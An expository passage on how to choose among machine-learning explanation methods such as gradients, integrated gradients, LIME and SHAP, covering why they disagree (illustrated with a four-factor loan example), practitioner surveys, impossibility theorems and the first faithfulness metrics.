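# Choosing among interpretability methods, and whether faithfulness metrics can guide the choice

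## What is being chosen, and what does faithfulness mean?

In machine learning, an explanation method takes a model and one of its outputs and returns an account of why the model produced that output. The account may be a list of numbers, a few highlighted words, a paragraph of English or a diagram of the model's internal parts. Hospitals, banks and software teams use these methods because they cannot find the reasons by inspecting the model directly. A neural network computes its output through a long series of arithmetic operations on learned numbers, often billions of them, and none of those numbers is labeled with what it represents.

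Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report "dozens" of interpretability methods from the past decade, and their survey covers only methods that assign numbers to parts of the input. Two methods often give different explanations of the same output, so anyone who wants an explanation has to pick a method first. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which tries to bring 26 methods into one framework, opens by acknowledging that it is unclear when one method is preferable to another.

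The natural criterion for choosing an interpretability method is faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Researchers have proposed many faithfulness metrics, which are formulas or procedures for scoring it. It is unclear whether these scores are sound, but if they are, we can simply choose the method that scores best.

### The methods

Most popular methods work on features, which are individual pieces of the input, such as a pixel, a word or the number of payments a borrower has missed. An attribution is an explanation that gives each feature a number for its importance to one output.

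The gradient is the attribution that takes the least compute. For each feature, it gives the slope of the model's score, or how fast the score would change if the feature changed slightly. The slope can mislead where the score has levelled off, because a feature that raised the score to a plateau may have a slope near zero there. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which adds almost no compute and has the same weakness.

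Integrated gradients deals with plateaus by looking at the whole climb. The user picks a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of anything interesting, such as an all-black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline $b$ to the real input $x$, averages each feature's slope along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that feature travelled:

$$A_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 s_i\big(b + t\,(x - b)\big)\, dt$$

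Here $A_i$ is the attribution to feature $i$, $s_i$ is the slope of the model's score $f$ with respect to that feature, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, the difference between the model's scores at the input and the baseline. In practice, software approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 steps, according to Sarpong and Commey.

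Occlusion replaces one feature, or one patch of an image, with a reference value, runs the model again and records how far the score falls, so it needs no slopes. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution.

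SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's joint earnings among its members. Each member gets the average amount they add when they join the group, taken over all possible joining orders. SHAP treats the features as the members and the model's score as the earnings. The exact calculation takes $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ features, which is impractical beyond about 20 features, so software usually samples orders or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model.

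Part of SHAP's appeal is Shapley's proof that only his way of dividing credit satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. But the proof does not define what it means for a feature to be absent, and Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that different definitions lead to very different attributions. They recommend Baseline Shapley, in which an absent feature takes its value from one chosen baseline.

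*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) sorts the popular methods into those that use gradients and those, like LIME and SHAP, that alter the input and watch the output. An outsider can use the second kind, which requires only the ability to run the model. Gradients require access to the model's workings and a score that changes smoothly, which rules out models built from decision trees. LIME and SHAP also produce different kinds of numbers. A LIME coefficient is a slope in a fitted line, while a SHAP value is a share of a total, so people who compare the two tend to compare which features rank highest.

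A rationale is a set of features identified as important, without numerical scores, such as the five words in a film review that led a model to classify it as positive. Often a rationale consists of the few highest-scoring features in an attribution, but some methods select the set directly.

Language models added another option, the written self-explanation, which is text a model produces about its own answer. The model writes it either on request after answering or before answering, as reasoning text called a chain of thought. It generates this text one piece at a time, like any other text, and no step inspects the computation behind the answer.

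Researchers find circuits by ablation, which means switching off or replacing a model's internal parts to see which changes damage its performance on some task. A circuit is the subset of parts and connections that, on this evidence, carries out the task. It usually describes how the model handles a whole class of inputs, whereas an attribution concerns a single input.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

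Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers in natural language processing kept conflating two of the ways an explanation can be good. They use *plausibility* for how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* for how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. "Reasoning" here means whatever computation leads to the output.

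Jacovi and Goldberg's main example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model reached it. The judge will probably ignore an unfaithful explanation that looks absurd, but may act on one that looks sensible. They convincingly suggest that the second case may be the worst of all.

It is also easy to build. Suppose a developer trains a second network to explain the first, using explanations that people wrote. The second network will learn to write explanations that people find natural, but nothing in that training ties them to the first network's computation. A language model's account of its own answer may be unfaithful for a similar reason, since the model learned to write from human text, but one would have to test a given account to find out.

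One tempting way round the problem is to measure whether explanations help people do their jobs. Jacovi and Goldberg have a neat counterexample. Imagine a system that highlights words in a text, supposedly the ones behind the model's answer. When the model is right, the system highlights random content words. When the model is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the highlighted commas, so they trust the model more often when it is right, and their performance improves. Yet every highlight is random. The system is useful and completely unfaithful, so better decisions by users are no evidence of faithfulness. (They may still be a perfectly good reason to use the system, if decisions are all one cares about.)

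What counts as the model's reasoning process is harder to define. Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent formal definition in the literature. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define a faithful explanation more modestly, as one that accurately represents the model's *behaviour* for a particular input. An explanation can do this without describing the model's reasoning process. Two models could agree on every input but compute their outputs differently, just as two programs can sort every list correctly using different procedures. An account of behaviour would fit both models equally well, even though an account of the computation could be right about only one.

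According to Jacovi and Goldberg, much of the literature deals with this gap by assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The assumption is convenient because an outsider can test a model's behaviour, but the sorting programs suggest that it is false in general. Defining faithfulness by behaviour is often enough for attributions and rationales. For circuits, the difference between behaviour and reasoning matters a great deal, because a circuit is a claim about the model's internals.

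Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation short enough to read leaves out most of what the model does, so it will fail to match the model on some inputs, and a determined critic can nearly always find one. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and suggest that researchers ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. This is sensible, but it requires a way to measure faithfulness.

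### Why there is usually no answer key

People ordinarily check a measuring instrument on cases where they already know the answer, as when a laboratory tests a scale with a known weight. Such cases are scarce for explanations because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, if people understood the model, "interpretation would be unnecessary". Krishna and colleagues likewise note that the true importance of each feature is typically unavailable in practice.

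Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that grading explanations against human labels measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. A researcher could, for example, ask people to underline the words that make a film review positive and then count how many of those words an explanation picks out. The underlining records what people regard as good reasons, which may differ from what the model uses. If the model has learned to rely on exclamation marks, a faithful explanation would point to them and get a poor grade, while an unfaithful one that pointed to "wonderful" would get a good grade. Human labels are also a poor guide when the model is wrong, which is when people most want an explanation, because the reasons a person would give for the right answer are of little help in finding out what the model did.

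So the answer key is missing because nobody understands the model, but even full understanding need not supply one. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a thesis on explanation methods, takes a text classifier simple enough to understand completely and finds "two equally valid perspectives" on what the correct explanation of its output should be. One is the list of Shapley values, which give each word an average weight across variations on the sentence. The other is the minimal sufficient subset, the smallest set of words that is enough by itself to produce the output on this particular sentence. The two explanations can differ on which words mattered.

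### One loan application, two explanations

Consumer credit is a cleaner case, and explanations matter there because American lenders must give reasons when they turn an applicant down. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure developed at the bank Wells Fargo. A model estimates the probability $p$ that an applicant will default, and the bank declines applicants above some threshold. To explain a refusal, the bank picks a reference applicant whom it would approve and compares the two applicants' log-odds of default, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Log-odds rise with the probability and are the scale on which lenders typically fit such models. The bank then divides the gap in log-odds among the factors on which the applicants differ.

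Shanklin and colleagues supply a small example of how this can go. Take an applicant with four marks against her:

- a short credit history
- high utilisation, meaning that she uses a large share of the credit available to her
- a delinquency, or missed payment
- several recent inquiries from lenders

The reference applicant has none of these. In the model, short history and high utilisation raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together; either one alone does nothing. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is true. The declined applicant therefore scores 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5 above the reference. (The sizes are for easy arithmetic. A real gap of 9.5 would multiply the odds of default by more than 13,000.)

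One way to explain the 9.5 is to remove one factor at a time, as occlusion does, and attribute to each factor the resulting fall in the score. Giving the applicant a long credit history removes the combination of short history and high utilisation, so the score falls to 5.5 and short history gets 4. Lowering only her utilisation also removes the combination, so utilisation gets 4 too. Removing only the delinquency lowers the score to 6.5, a fall of 3, and removing only the inquiries lowers it to 7, a fall of 2.5.

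Shapley values start from the other end. Begin with the reference applicant and switch the factors to the declined applicant's values one by one, recording what each switch adds. Four factors can switch in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. Delinquency adds 3 in every one of them, and inquiries always add 2.5. Short history adds 4 if high utilisation is already in place, and nothing if it is not. Utilisation comes before history in exactly half the orders, so the average for short history is

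$$\frac{12 \times 4 + 12 \times 0}{24} = 2.$$

By the same reasoning, high utilisation gets 2. Nair and colleagues reach this split by a shortcut. They average a factor's effect of 4 when the other factor is at the declined applicant's value with its effect of 0 when the other is at the reference value.

| Factor | Removing one at a time | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 4 | 2 |
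| High utilisation | 4 | 2 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sum | 13.5 | 9.5 |

If the lender told applicants its two biggest reasons, it would name short history and high utilisation using one-at-a-time removal, but delinquency and inquiries using Shapley values. The two lists have no reason in common, even though both are calculated correctly for the same applicant and the same model.

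Two gradient-based methods disagree in the same way. We can write the model as $4hu + 3d + 2.5q$, where each letter stands for one factor and equals 1 for the applicant and 0 for the reference. The gradient at the applicant's values is 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, the same as one-at-a-time removal. Integrated gradients, with the reference as baseline, gives 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, the same as Shapley.

Each letter can be defended. Shanklin and colleagues imagine that the utilisation figure was a reporting error. Correcting it would lower the applicant's score by 4, more than fixing her delinquency or her inquiries would, but the letter based on the Shapley values would give her no reason to check it. The Shapley values, however, correctly add up to the 9.5 to be explained, while the removal values add up to 13.5 because they count the joint effect of 4 twice.

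*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that an exact total shows only that the allocation accounts for the chosen comparison, not that the reference was a sensible choice. If the lender had picked an approved applicant who also had a short history, utilisation would get the full 4 and history would get nothing, but the total would still be exactly 9.5.

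It would be premature to side with removal either, and Shanklin and colleagues do not, because removal can miss a penalty that applies if *either* of two factors is present. Suppose the loan model applies the penalty of 4 log-odds for a short history, high utilisation, or both. The applicant has both, so fixing one leaves the penalty in place. Removal therefore gives each factor zero, and the penalty appears nowhere in the explanation. The Shapley values are 2 and 2, the same as under the original rule. This is a more reasonable division of the blame, but the Shapley values alone cannot distinguish a model that penalises the combination from one that penalises either factor.

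The two attributions differ even though the model's complete formula fits on one line. Both are true of that formula, but one describes what would change if a single factor were different, and the other describes how to divide up a total. A loan officer might find either letter convincing, so the lender can't use plausibility to choose between them. It has room for only two reasons and needs some other basis for choosing which pair to give.

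## Why do explanation methods disagree, and how do people choose between them now?

A lender with two conflicting letters is in a common position. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies, mostly in technology and finance, who all used methods such as LIME and SHAP daily. Twenty-two said they almost always run several methods on the same output, and 21 (84%) said they had often seen the methods disagree. The sample is small and includes only people who already used such tools, so it can't be used to estimate how common disagreement is across the industry.

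The interviews were most useful for defining what counts as a disagreement. All but one of the participants thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, because a LIME coefficient and a SHAP value are different kinds of quantity. Instead, they compared which features ranked highest (21 participants), whether each one pushed the output up or down (19), the order of the top features (18), and the relative ranking of particular features, such as salary and credit score (16). They typically read only the top five to ten features. One participant recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

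### Measuring disagreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Let $T_a$ be the $k$ features with the largest attributions in explanation $a$, ignoring plus and minus signs, and let $T_b$ be the same for explanation $b$. Let $r_a(s)$ be the position of feature $s$ in explanation $a$'s ranking. Then

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}$$

$$\text{rank agreement} = \frac{|\{s \in T_a \cap T_b : r_a(s) = r_b(s)\}|}{k}$$

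$$\text{sign agreement} = \frac{|\{s \in T_a \cap T_b : \text{sign}_a(s) = \text{sign}_b(s)\}|}{k}$$

Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that the two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it holds the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts it only if it pushes the output in the same direction in both. Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same direction.

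The last two measures apply to any set of features the user cares about. Spearman's rank correlation runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

For the loan applicant, one-at-a-time removal ranks short history and high utilisation highest, while the Shapley values rank delinquency and inquiries highest. Feature agreement is 0 with $k = 2$ and 2/3 with $k = 3$, and it has to be 1 with $k = 4$ because there are only four features. Rank agreement is 0 for every $k$, and the rank correlation is about −0.78. So two explanations can seem to disagree completely or agree perfectly, depending on the measure and on $k$.

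Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six methods: LIME, the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that fits a weighted linear model) and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input). They used four datasets:

- COMPAS, with seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, whom a commercial tool had rated as high or low risk
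- German Credit, with twenty features for each of 1,000 loan applicants
- AG News, a collection of sentences from news articles, sorted by topic
- photographs, which they fed to a standard image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection

For methods that rely on random samples, they either increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much or used far more samples than earlier work recommended, so sampling noise is unlikely to account for much of the disagreement.

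On COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. Feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures, partly because the researchers compared the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists must share at least three features, and two random lists would have an average feature agreement of 0.71, so a value around 0.7 on this dataset would not be evidence that the methods agree.

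The clearest numbers come from text and images.

| Data | Methods compared | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| News text | Most pairs | Rank agreement, top 11 words | Below 0.1 |
| News text | Gradient and gradient times input | Feature agreement, top 11 words | 0.61 |
| News text | LIME with the others | Rank correlation | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| News text | KernelSHAP with the others | Rank correlation | 0.2 to 0.4 |
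| Images, by region | LIME and KernelSHAP | Rank correlation | 0.90 |
| Images, by region | LIME and KernelSHAP | Feature agreement | 0.95 |
| Images, by region | LIME and KernelSHAP | Rank agreement | 0.85 |
| Images, by pixel | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation | 0.001 |

(The average news sentence has about 44 words, so two random lists of 11 would share a quarter of their words and put about 2% of them in the same position.)

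On images, LIME and KernelSHAP gave nearly matching explanations when the features were whole regions, such as the outline of a dog, but two gradient methods that work on single pixels gave unrelated ones. Disagreement was worse on German Credit than on COMPAS and worst on text, which suggests that it increases with the number of features. It was also at least as bad for neural networks as for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model.

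### Eight methods, one recipe

Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to summarise, so different methods may get them wrong in different ways. Two members of the same team helped to develop another account, on which no method need be wrong. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods all fit a simple function to the model around the input and return the simple function's coefficients as the explanation. In symbols, each method finds

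$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_0$ is the input to explain, and $\mathcal{G}$ is a family of simple functions, which are linear for all eight methods. The method draws random changes $\xi$ from a distribution $\mathcal{Z}$, called the neighbourhood, and applies them to the input. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly a function $g$ in $\mathcal{G}$ matches $f$ on the altered input, and $g^*$ is the function in $\mathcal{G}$ with the lowest average loss. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss.

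| Method | How it alters the input | What the linear function must match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Adds vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Adds larger noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME (a variant of LIME) | Adds the same kind of noise as SmoothGrad | Scores |
| Gradient times input | Shrinks the whole input very slightly | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | Shrinks the whole input by any factor from 1 down to 0 | Slopes |
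| LIME | Switches off combinations of features, with most weight on small changes | Scores |
| KernelSHAP | Switches off combinations of features, with weights from Shapley's formula | Scores |
| Occlusion | Works on one feature at a time | Scores |

The loan model shows how two fits can both be right, each for different changes to the inputs. Adding up the attributions for a set of factors gives a prediction of how far the applicant's score will fall when those factors change to their reference values. If only her credit history changes, the score falls by 4. One-at-a-time removal predicts 4, while the Shapley values predict 2. If her history and utilisation both change, the score again falls by 4. The Shapley values correctly predict 2 + 2 = 4, while removal predicts 8. Removal is exact for any single change to this applicant, whereas the Shapley values are a compromise over all combinations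 of changes.

Methods can disagree even about a linear model, where there is nothing to approximate. Suppose the score is $2a + b$, and for this input $a = 0.5$ and $b = 3$. The gradient is 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, so $a$ ranks first. Gradient times input is 1 for $a$ and 3 for $b$, so $b$ ranks first. The rankings differ because the gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each feature, while gradient times input measures how much each feature contributes to the score.

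This explains a pattern that Krishna and colleagues had found on COMPAS. The gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but any method from the first pair strongly disagreed with any method from the second. Han and colleagues found a similar split when they explained 100 predictions of a neural network trained on World Health Organization life expectancy data. SmoothGrad and the gradient formed one group, and LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input formed the other. The split is less clear on text, where the gradient and gradient times input agreed better than most pairs. Some well-known methods, such as Grad-CAM, do not fit the recipe.

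If every explanation is a fit to some neighbourhood, one might still hope for a fit that is good everywhere. Han and colleagues rule this out with what they call a "no free lunch" theorem. Define the distance between the model and the simple functions as the worst error of the best simple function:

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \max_{x} \; \ell(f, g, x)$$

The theorem is that however well an explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least $d$. This follows because the explanation is itself one of the simple functions, and every simple function differs from the model by at least $d$ at some input. The explanation's worst error is therefore at least $d$ in any neighbourhood that contains that input.

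The theorem guarantees that a bad neighbourhood exists, but that neighbourhood might contain only inputs that nobody would ever submit. It also guarantees nothing if the model is one of the simple functions, because $d$ is then zero. But it does show that it makes no sense to ask for the best explanation of a complex model without first choosing a neighbourhood.

The same goes for tests of explanations. Han and colleagues altered the features that each method ranked as *least* important and measured how far the prediction moved, so that less movement meant a better explanation. When they altered features by setting them to zero, the five methods in the second group did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the gradient did best. The kind of alteration decided the winner, which is a bad sign for any metric that works by altering the input. (Whether the metrics in common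 use conflict in practice is a separate question, for a later section.)

### How practitioners choose

These differences would matter little if practitioners knew which neighbourhood they wanted. To see how practitioners choose, Krishna and colleagues ran an online study with 25 people, 13 from academia and 12 from industry. (The paper's introduction gives the total as 24.) Each participant saw five pairs of explanations, with both explanations in a pair covering the same prediction by a neural network trained on COMPAS. Participants judged whether the two agreed and, if not, which one to rely on.

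In 68% of the responses, participants thought the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. For each pair of methods, the researchers had picked the defendant on whom the two rankings agreed most, according to the paper's appendix. Randomly chosen defendants would probably have produced more disagreement.

When participants saw a disagreement, they answered "it depends" 38% of the time. Otherwise they had clear favourites. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7.0%. Their reasons fell into three main groups.

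About 33% thought one method was inherently better because of its theory, its stability or simply because its paper was newer. Another 32% chose the explanation that better matched their intuition about which features should matter, so they were judging plausibility rather than faithfulness. A further 23% said that LIME and SHAP are the right methods for tabular data. Some gave no other reason, and one wrote just "I use LIME for structured data".

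At the end, the researchers asked participants about their own work. Of the 19 who had used explanation methods and answered the question, 14 had seen methods disagree. Seven of the 14 resolved the disagreements by personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Five had no way to resolve them, and one of these hoped the research community would provide some guidance. The other two said they would use a faithfulness metric.

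The paper's headline figure is that 86% of responses, from 12 of 14 people, relied on arbitrary heuristics or had no answer. The 14 were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the usual 95% interval would run from about 60% to 96%. Even so, the replies give little sign that the profession has a method. In *XAI-Units*, a set of tests on hand-built models with known answers, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) still describe practitioners as facing contradictory attributions with no clear way to tell which is better.

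### A rule for linear models

Han and colleagues propose a better way to choose than picking a favourite: use a method only if it passes a test they call model recovery. When a model is simple enough to serve as its own explanation, the method should return that model exactly. The reasoning is that if a method can't explain a linear model correctly, there is little reason to trust it on a neural network.

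The result depends on the type of input. For continuous inputs, such as income or temperature, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME recover a linear model's weights. The other five methods return each weight multiplied by the input value, so they fail. Han and colleagues confirmed most of this on a linear regression for the life-expectancy data. They note that integrated gradients would pass without its final multiplication by the input.

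Methods that only switch features on and off can also miss the effect of continuous inputs. If the model's score follows a wave that is zero at both the input's actual value and its "off" value, these methods will measure no effect, however much the score varies in between.

LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion all pass for on/off inputs. Han and colleagues find none of the eight methods suitable for inputs with several distinct values, such as a number of children, and suggest using the recipe to design a new one.

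This rule is a reasonable sanity check, and it conflicts with the custom of using LIME and SHAP for all tabular data. One weakness of using it to choose a method is that it assumes the correct explanation of a linear model is its weights. Someone who wants to know what produced *this* applicant's score might prefer the weights times the inputs, because a feature with a large weight and a value of zero adds nothing to the score. So the rule partly assumes an answer to the question on which the methods disagree.

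The rule also permits too many methods. The loan applicant's four factors are on/off inputs, so the rule allows both occlusion and KernelSHAP, the methods behind the lender's two conflicting letters. Han and colleagues accept that the user must then pick the neighbourhood that suits the context.

### What Shapley's theorem leaves open

One of the participants who appealed to theory preferred integrated gradients to SmoothGrad because of "the paper and axioms". An axiom here is a condition that any sensible attribution should meet. If only one method met all the axioms, it would be the one to choose.

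Shapley's theorem seems to deliver exactly this. Only his division meets all four of its fairness conditions:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Two members who always contribute the same amount get the same share.
- A member who never adds anything gets nothing.
- If the group plays two games, each member's share of the combined earnings is the sum of their shares in each.

But the theorem assumes we already know what every possible subset of members would earn. Most models need a value for every input, so the user has to choose values for the missing features before scoring any subset.

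Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give the two most common choices. Both keep the applicant's own values $x_S$ for the features in a subset $S$ and average the model's score over possible values $X_{\bar{S}}$ of the rest:

$$v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}}) \mid X_S = x_S\big] \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\big]$$

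The observational version, on the left, averages only over people who share the applicant's values for the features in $S$, while the interventional version, on the right, averages over everyone.

Suppose half of a bank's customers have both a missed payment and a late fee, and the other half have neither. The model adds 1 to the score for a missed payment and ignores late fees. The average score is 0.5, and an applicant with both scores 1, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two features.

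In the interventional version, filling in the late fee never changes the average score, so the missed payment is credited with 0.5 and the late fee with 0. In the observational version, filling in the late fee alone raises the average from 0.5 to 1, because everyone with a late fee has also missed a payment. Whichever factor is filled in first is credited with the full 0.5, so each factor averages 0.25 over the two orders.

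The observational version gives the late fee half the credit even though the model doesn't use it. This doesn't violate the condition that a member who adds nothing gets nothing, because the condition applies to the subset scores, and the late fee raises them in this version. Both attributions meet all four of Shapley's conditions. The interventional one looks better here, but calculating it requires running the model on customers with a late fee and no missed payment, and this bank has none.

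Integrated gradients also leaves the user free to choose a baseline. Any baseline gives attributions that add up correctly, so the axioms give no reason to prefer one. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, 2022) tried two baselines, one that sets every feature to zero and one that sets each to its minimum. The zero baseline generally did worse on their tasks, but they argue that nobody could have known this in advance without detailed knowledge of the data and the model.

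### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues go further and argue that the popular axioms can make an attribution *less* useful. They consider users who want to know how the model would behave if one feature changed somewhat and the others stayed the same. For example, a rejected applicant might ask whether a higher income would help her, or a hospital might ask whether its X-ray model reacts to a watermark in the corner of the image.

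The theorem covers methods that meet two axioms. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's score at the input and its average score over the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both axioms, but LIME and the plain gradient do not, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

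Suppose, for example, that a model scores applicants by income alone, that the applicant earns \$50,000, and that the baseline is \$30,000. The model gives a score of 5 at \$50,000 and 3 at \$30,000, so any complete method must attribute 5 − 3 = 2 to income. But the score might be rising at \$50,000, or it might have peaked at \$45,000 and be falling by \$50,000. The attribution is 2 in both cases, so the applicant cannot infer from it whether a raise would help. One could also give income any attribution by changing only the score at \$30,000, without affecting how the model scores people who earn about \$50,000.

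The general theorem assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the range of changes the user cares about, as \$30,000 does here. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a few straight-line pieces outside it, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size.

Suppose the user wants to tell two behaviours apart, such as rising and falling, and relies only on the attribution. *Specificity* is the probability of correctly accepting the first behaviour, and *sensitivity* is the probability of correctly detecting the second. Both are for the worst case among the models in question. The theorem is that

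$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

The reason is that there is always a rising model and a falling model with the same attribution. The user sees the same number for both, so she answers "falling" with the same probability $r$ for both. She is right about the falling model with probability $r$ and about the rising one with probability $1 - r$, which is no better overall than tossing a coin without looking at the attribution.

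In the theorem, "no better than random guessing" means that no way of reading SHAP values comes with a guarantee that holds for every model in the family. It doesn't mean that people who read SHAP values are wrong half the time. Bilodeau and colleagues correctly point out that ordinary statistical tests have to meet the same worst-case standard. But a bank has one model, trained in a particular way on particular data, and the pairs in the proof might rarely turn up in practice.

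The paper gives two answers to this. The first is a calculation for a simple family of one-feature models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the sign of any complete and linear attribution conflicts with the model's slope at $x = 1$ between 25% and 50% of the time.

The second answer comes from an experiment in which the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and explained 20 test examples for each network. To find the right answers, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and recorded the model's output. They then tested whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better or worse than guessing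 in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

I find the experiment the more worrying of the two answers because it used ordinary networks and data. However, the networks were small by current standards, and both tasks involved modest changes to a single feature, where one would expect local methods to have an advantage.

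Researchers do make the mistake the theorem warns against. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival. In general, a value near zero does not imply that. The lender has the same kind of problem. The Shapley values were the same whether the model penalised the combination or either factor alone, but correcting one factor would help the applicant only if the model penalised the combination.

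The theorem leaves some uses of these methods unaffected. If the model is linear, all the common methods recover its behaviour. If the change is small enough, the gradient is reliable, although how small depends on how sharply the model curves. The theorem also doesn't rule out using Shapley values to divide up a total, which is what they were designed for.

Günther and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a wider set of methods by asking what a person learns from an explanation. Before seeing it, the person knows the model's output for one input, which many models could have produced. The explanation rules some of these models out. Günther and colleagues call it *informative* only if the remaining models are less complex as a group, meaning roughly that they are less able to fit random patterns. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the person knows only that the model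 is smooth, and SHAP values are uninformative if the person knows only that it is a decision tree.

They conclude that nobody can learn anything "tangible" from such explanations, which seems too strong. A gradient gives the slope at one point, even if the model could do almost anything a short distance away. But their remedies are sensible. Gradients become informative if the developer can confirm that the model's slopes and curvature are small, and SHAP values become informative if the trees are shallow. The developer can instead show that the same explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

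Bilodeau and colleagues prefer to skip the explanation and run the model many times on altered inputs. Suppose a model's output can never change faster than its input, and we want to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials would detect such an effect at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. If features can change together, the number of trials needed grows quickly, to roughly 20,000 for ten features. But the loan applicant who suspects an error in her utilisation figure would need only one run of the model, with the corrected figure.

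## How do faithfulness metrics score an explanation?

Most faithfulness metrics score an explanation by changing part of the input, running the model again, and comparing the result with what should happen if the explanation is right.

Deciding what should have happened is hard because, as Shanklin and colleagues point out, the explanation alone doesn't determine it. One could read an attribution as a prediction of how far the score will fall when a feature changes, or only as a ranking. A rationale that names five words might mean that the model's answer depends on those words, or that those words would have been enough to produce it. Different readings require different tests, and Shanklin and colleagues sort eight metrics into three families on this basis.

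In the formulas below, $f$ is the score, usually a probability, that the model gives its original output, and $A_i$ is the attribution to feature $i$. For a set of features $S$, $x_{-S}$ is the input with those features removed, and $x_{+S}$ is the input with only those features kept.

### Predicting the change in score

The first family takes the numbers in an attribution literally. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed infidelity, which is the average squared gap between the change an attribution predicts and the change that occurs:

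$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\Big(\sum_i I_i A_i - \big[f(x) - f(x - I)\big]\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ lists the amounts to subtract from the features. The sum is the predicted fall in the score, and the square brackets contain the actual fall. Zero is a perfect result.

The user chooses the distribution of the perturbation $I$. The perturbation might move the whole input to a baseline, move a random subset of features there, or add noise to the baseline. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches, because most of the information in a few scattered pixels is also in their neighbours.

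The formula multiplies each attribution by the size of the change to the input. This suits attributions that are slopes, but not those that are shares of a total, such as Shapley values. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing attributions only within each kind.

Faithfulness correlation is a looser test. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define it over all sets of $n$ features:

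$$\text{faithfulness correlation} = \underset{|S| = n}{\text{corr}}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} A_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{-S})\Big)$$

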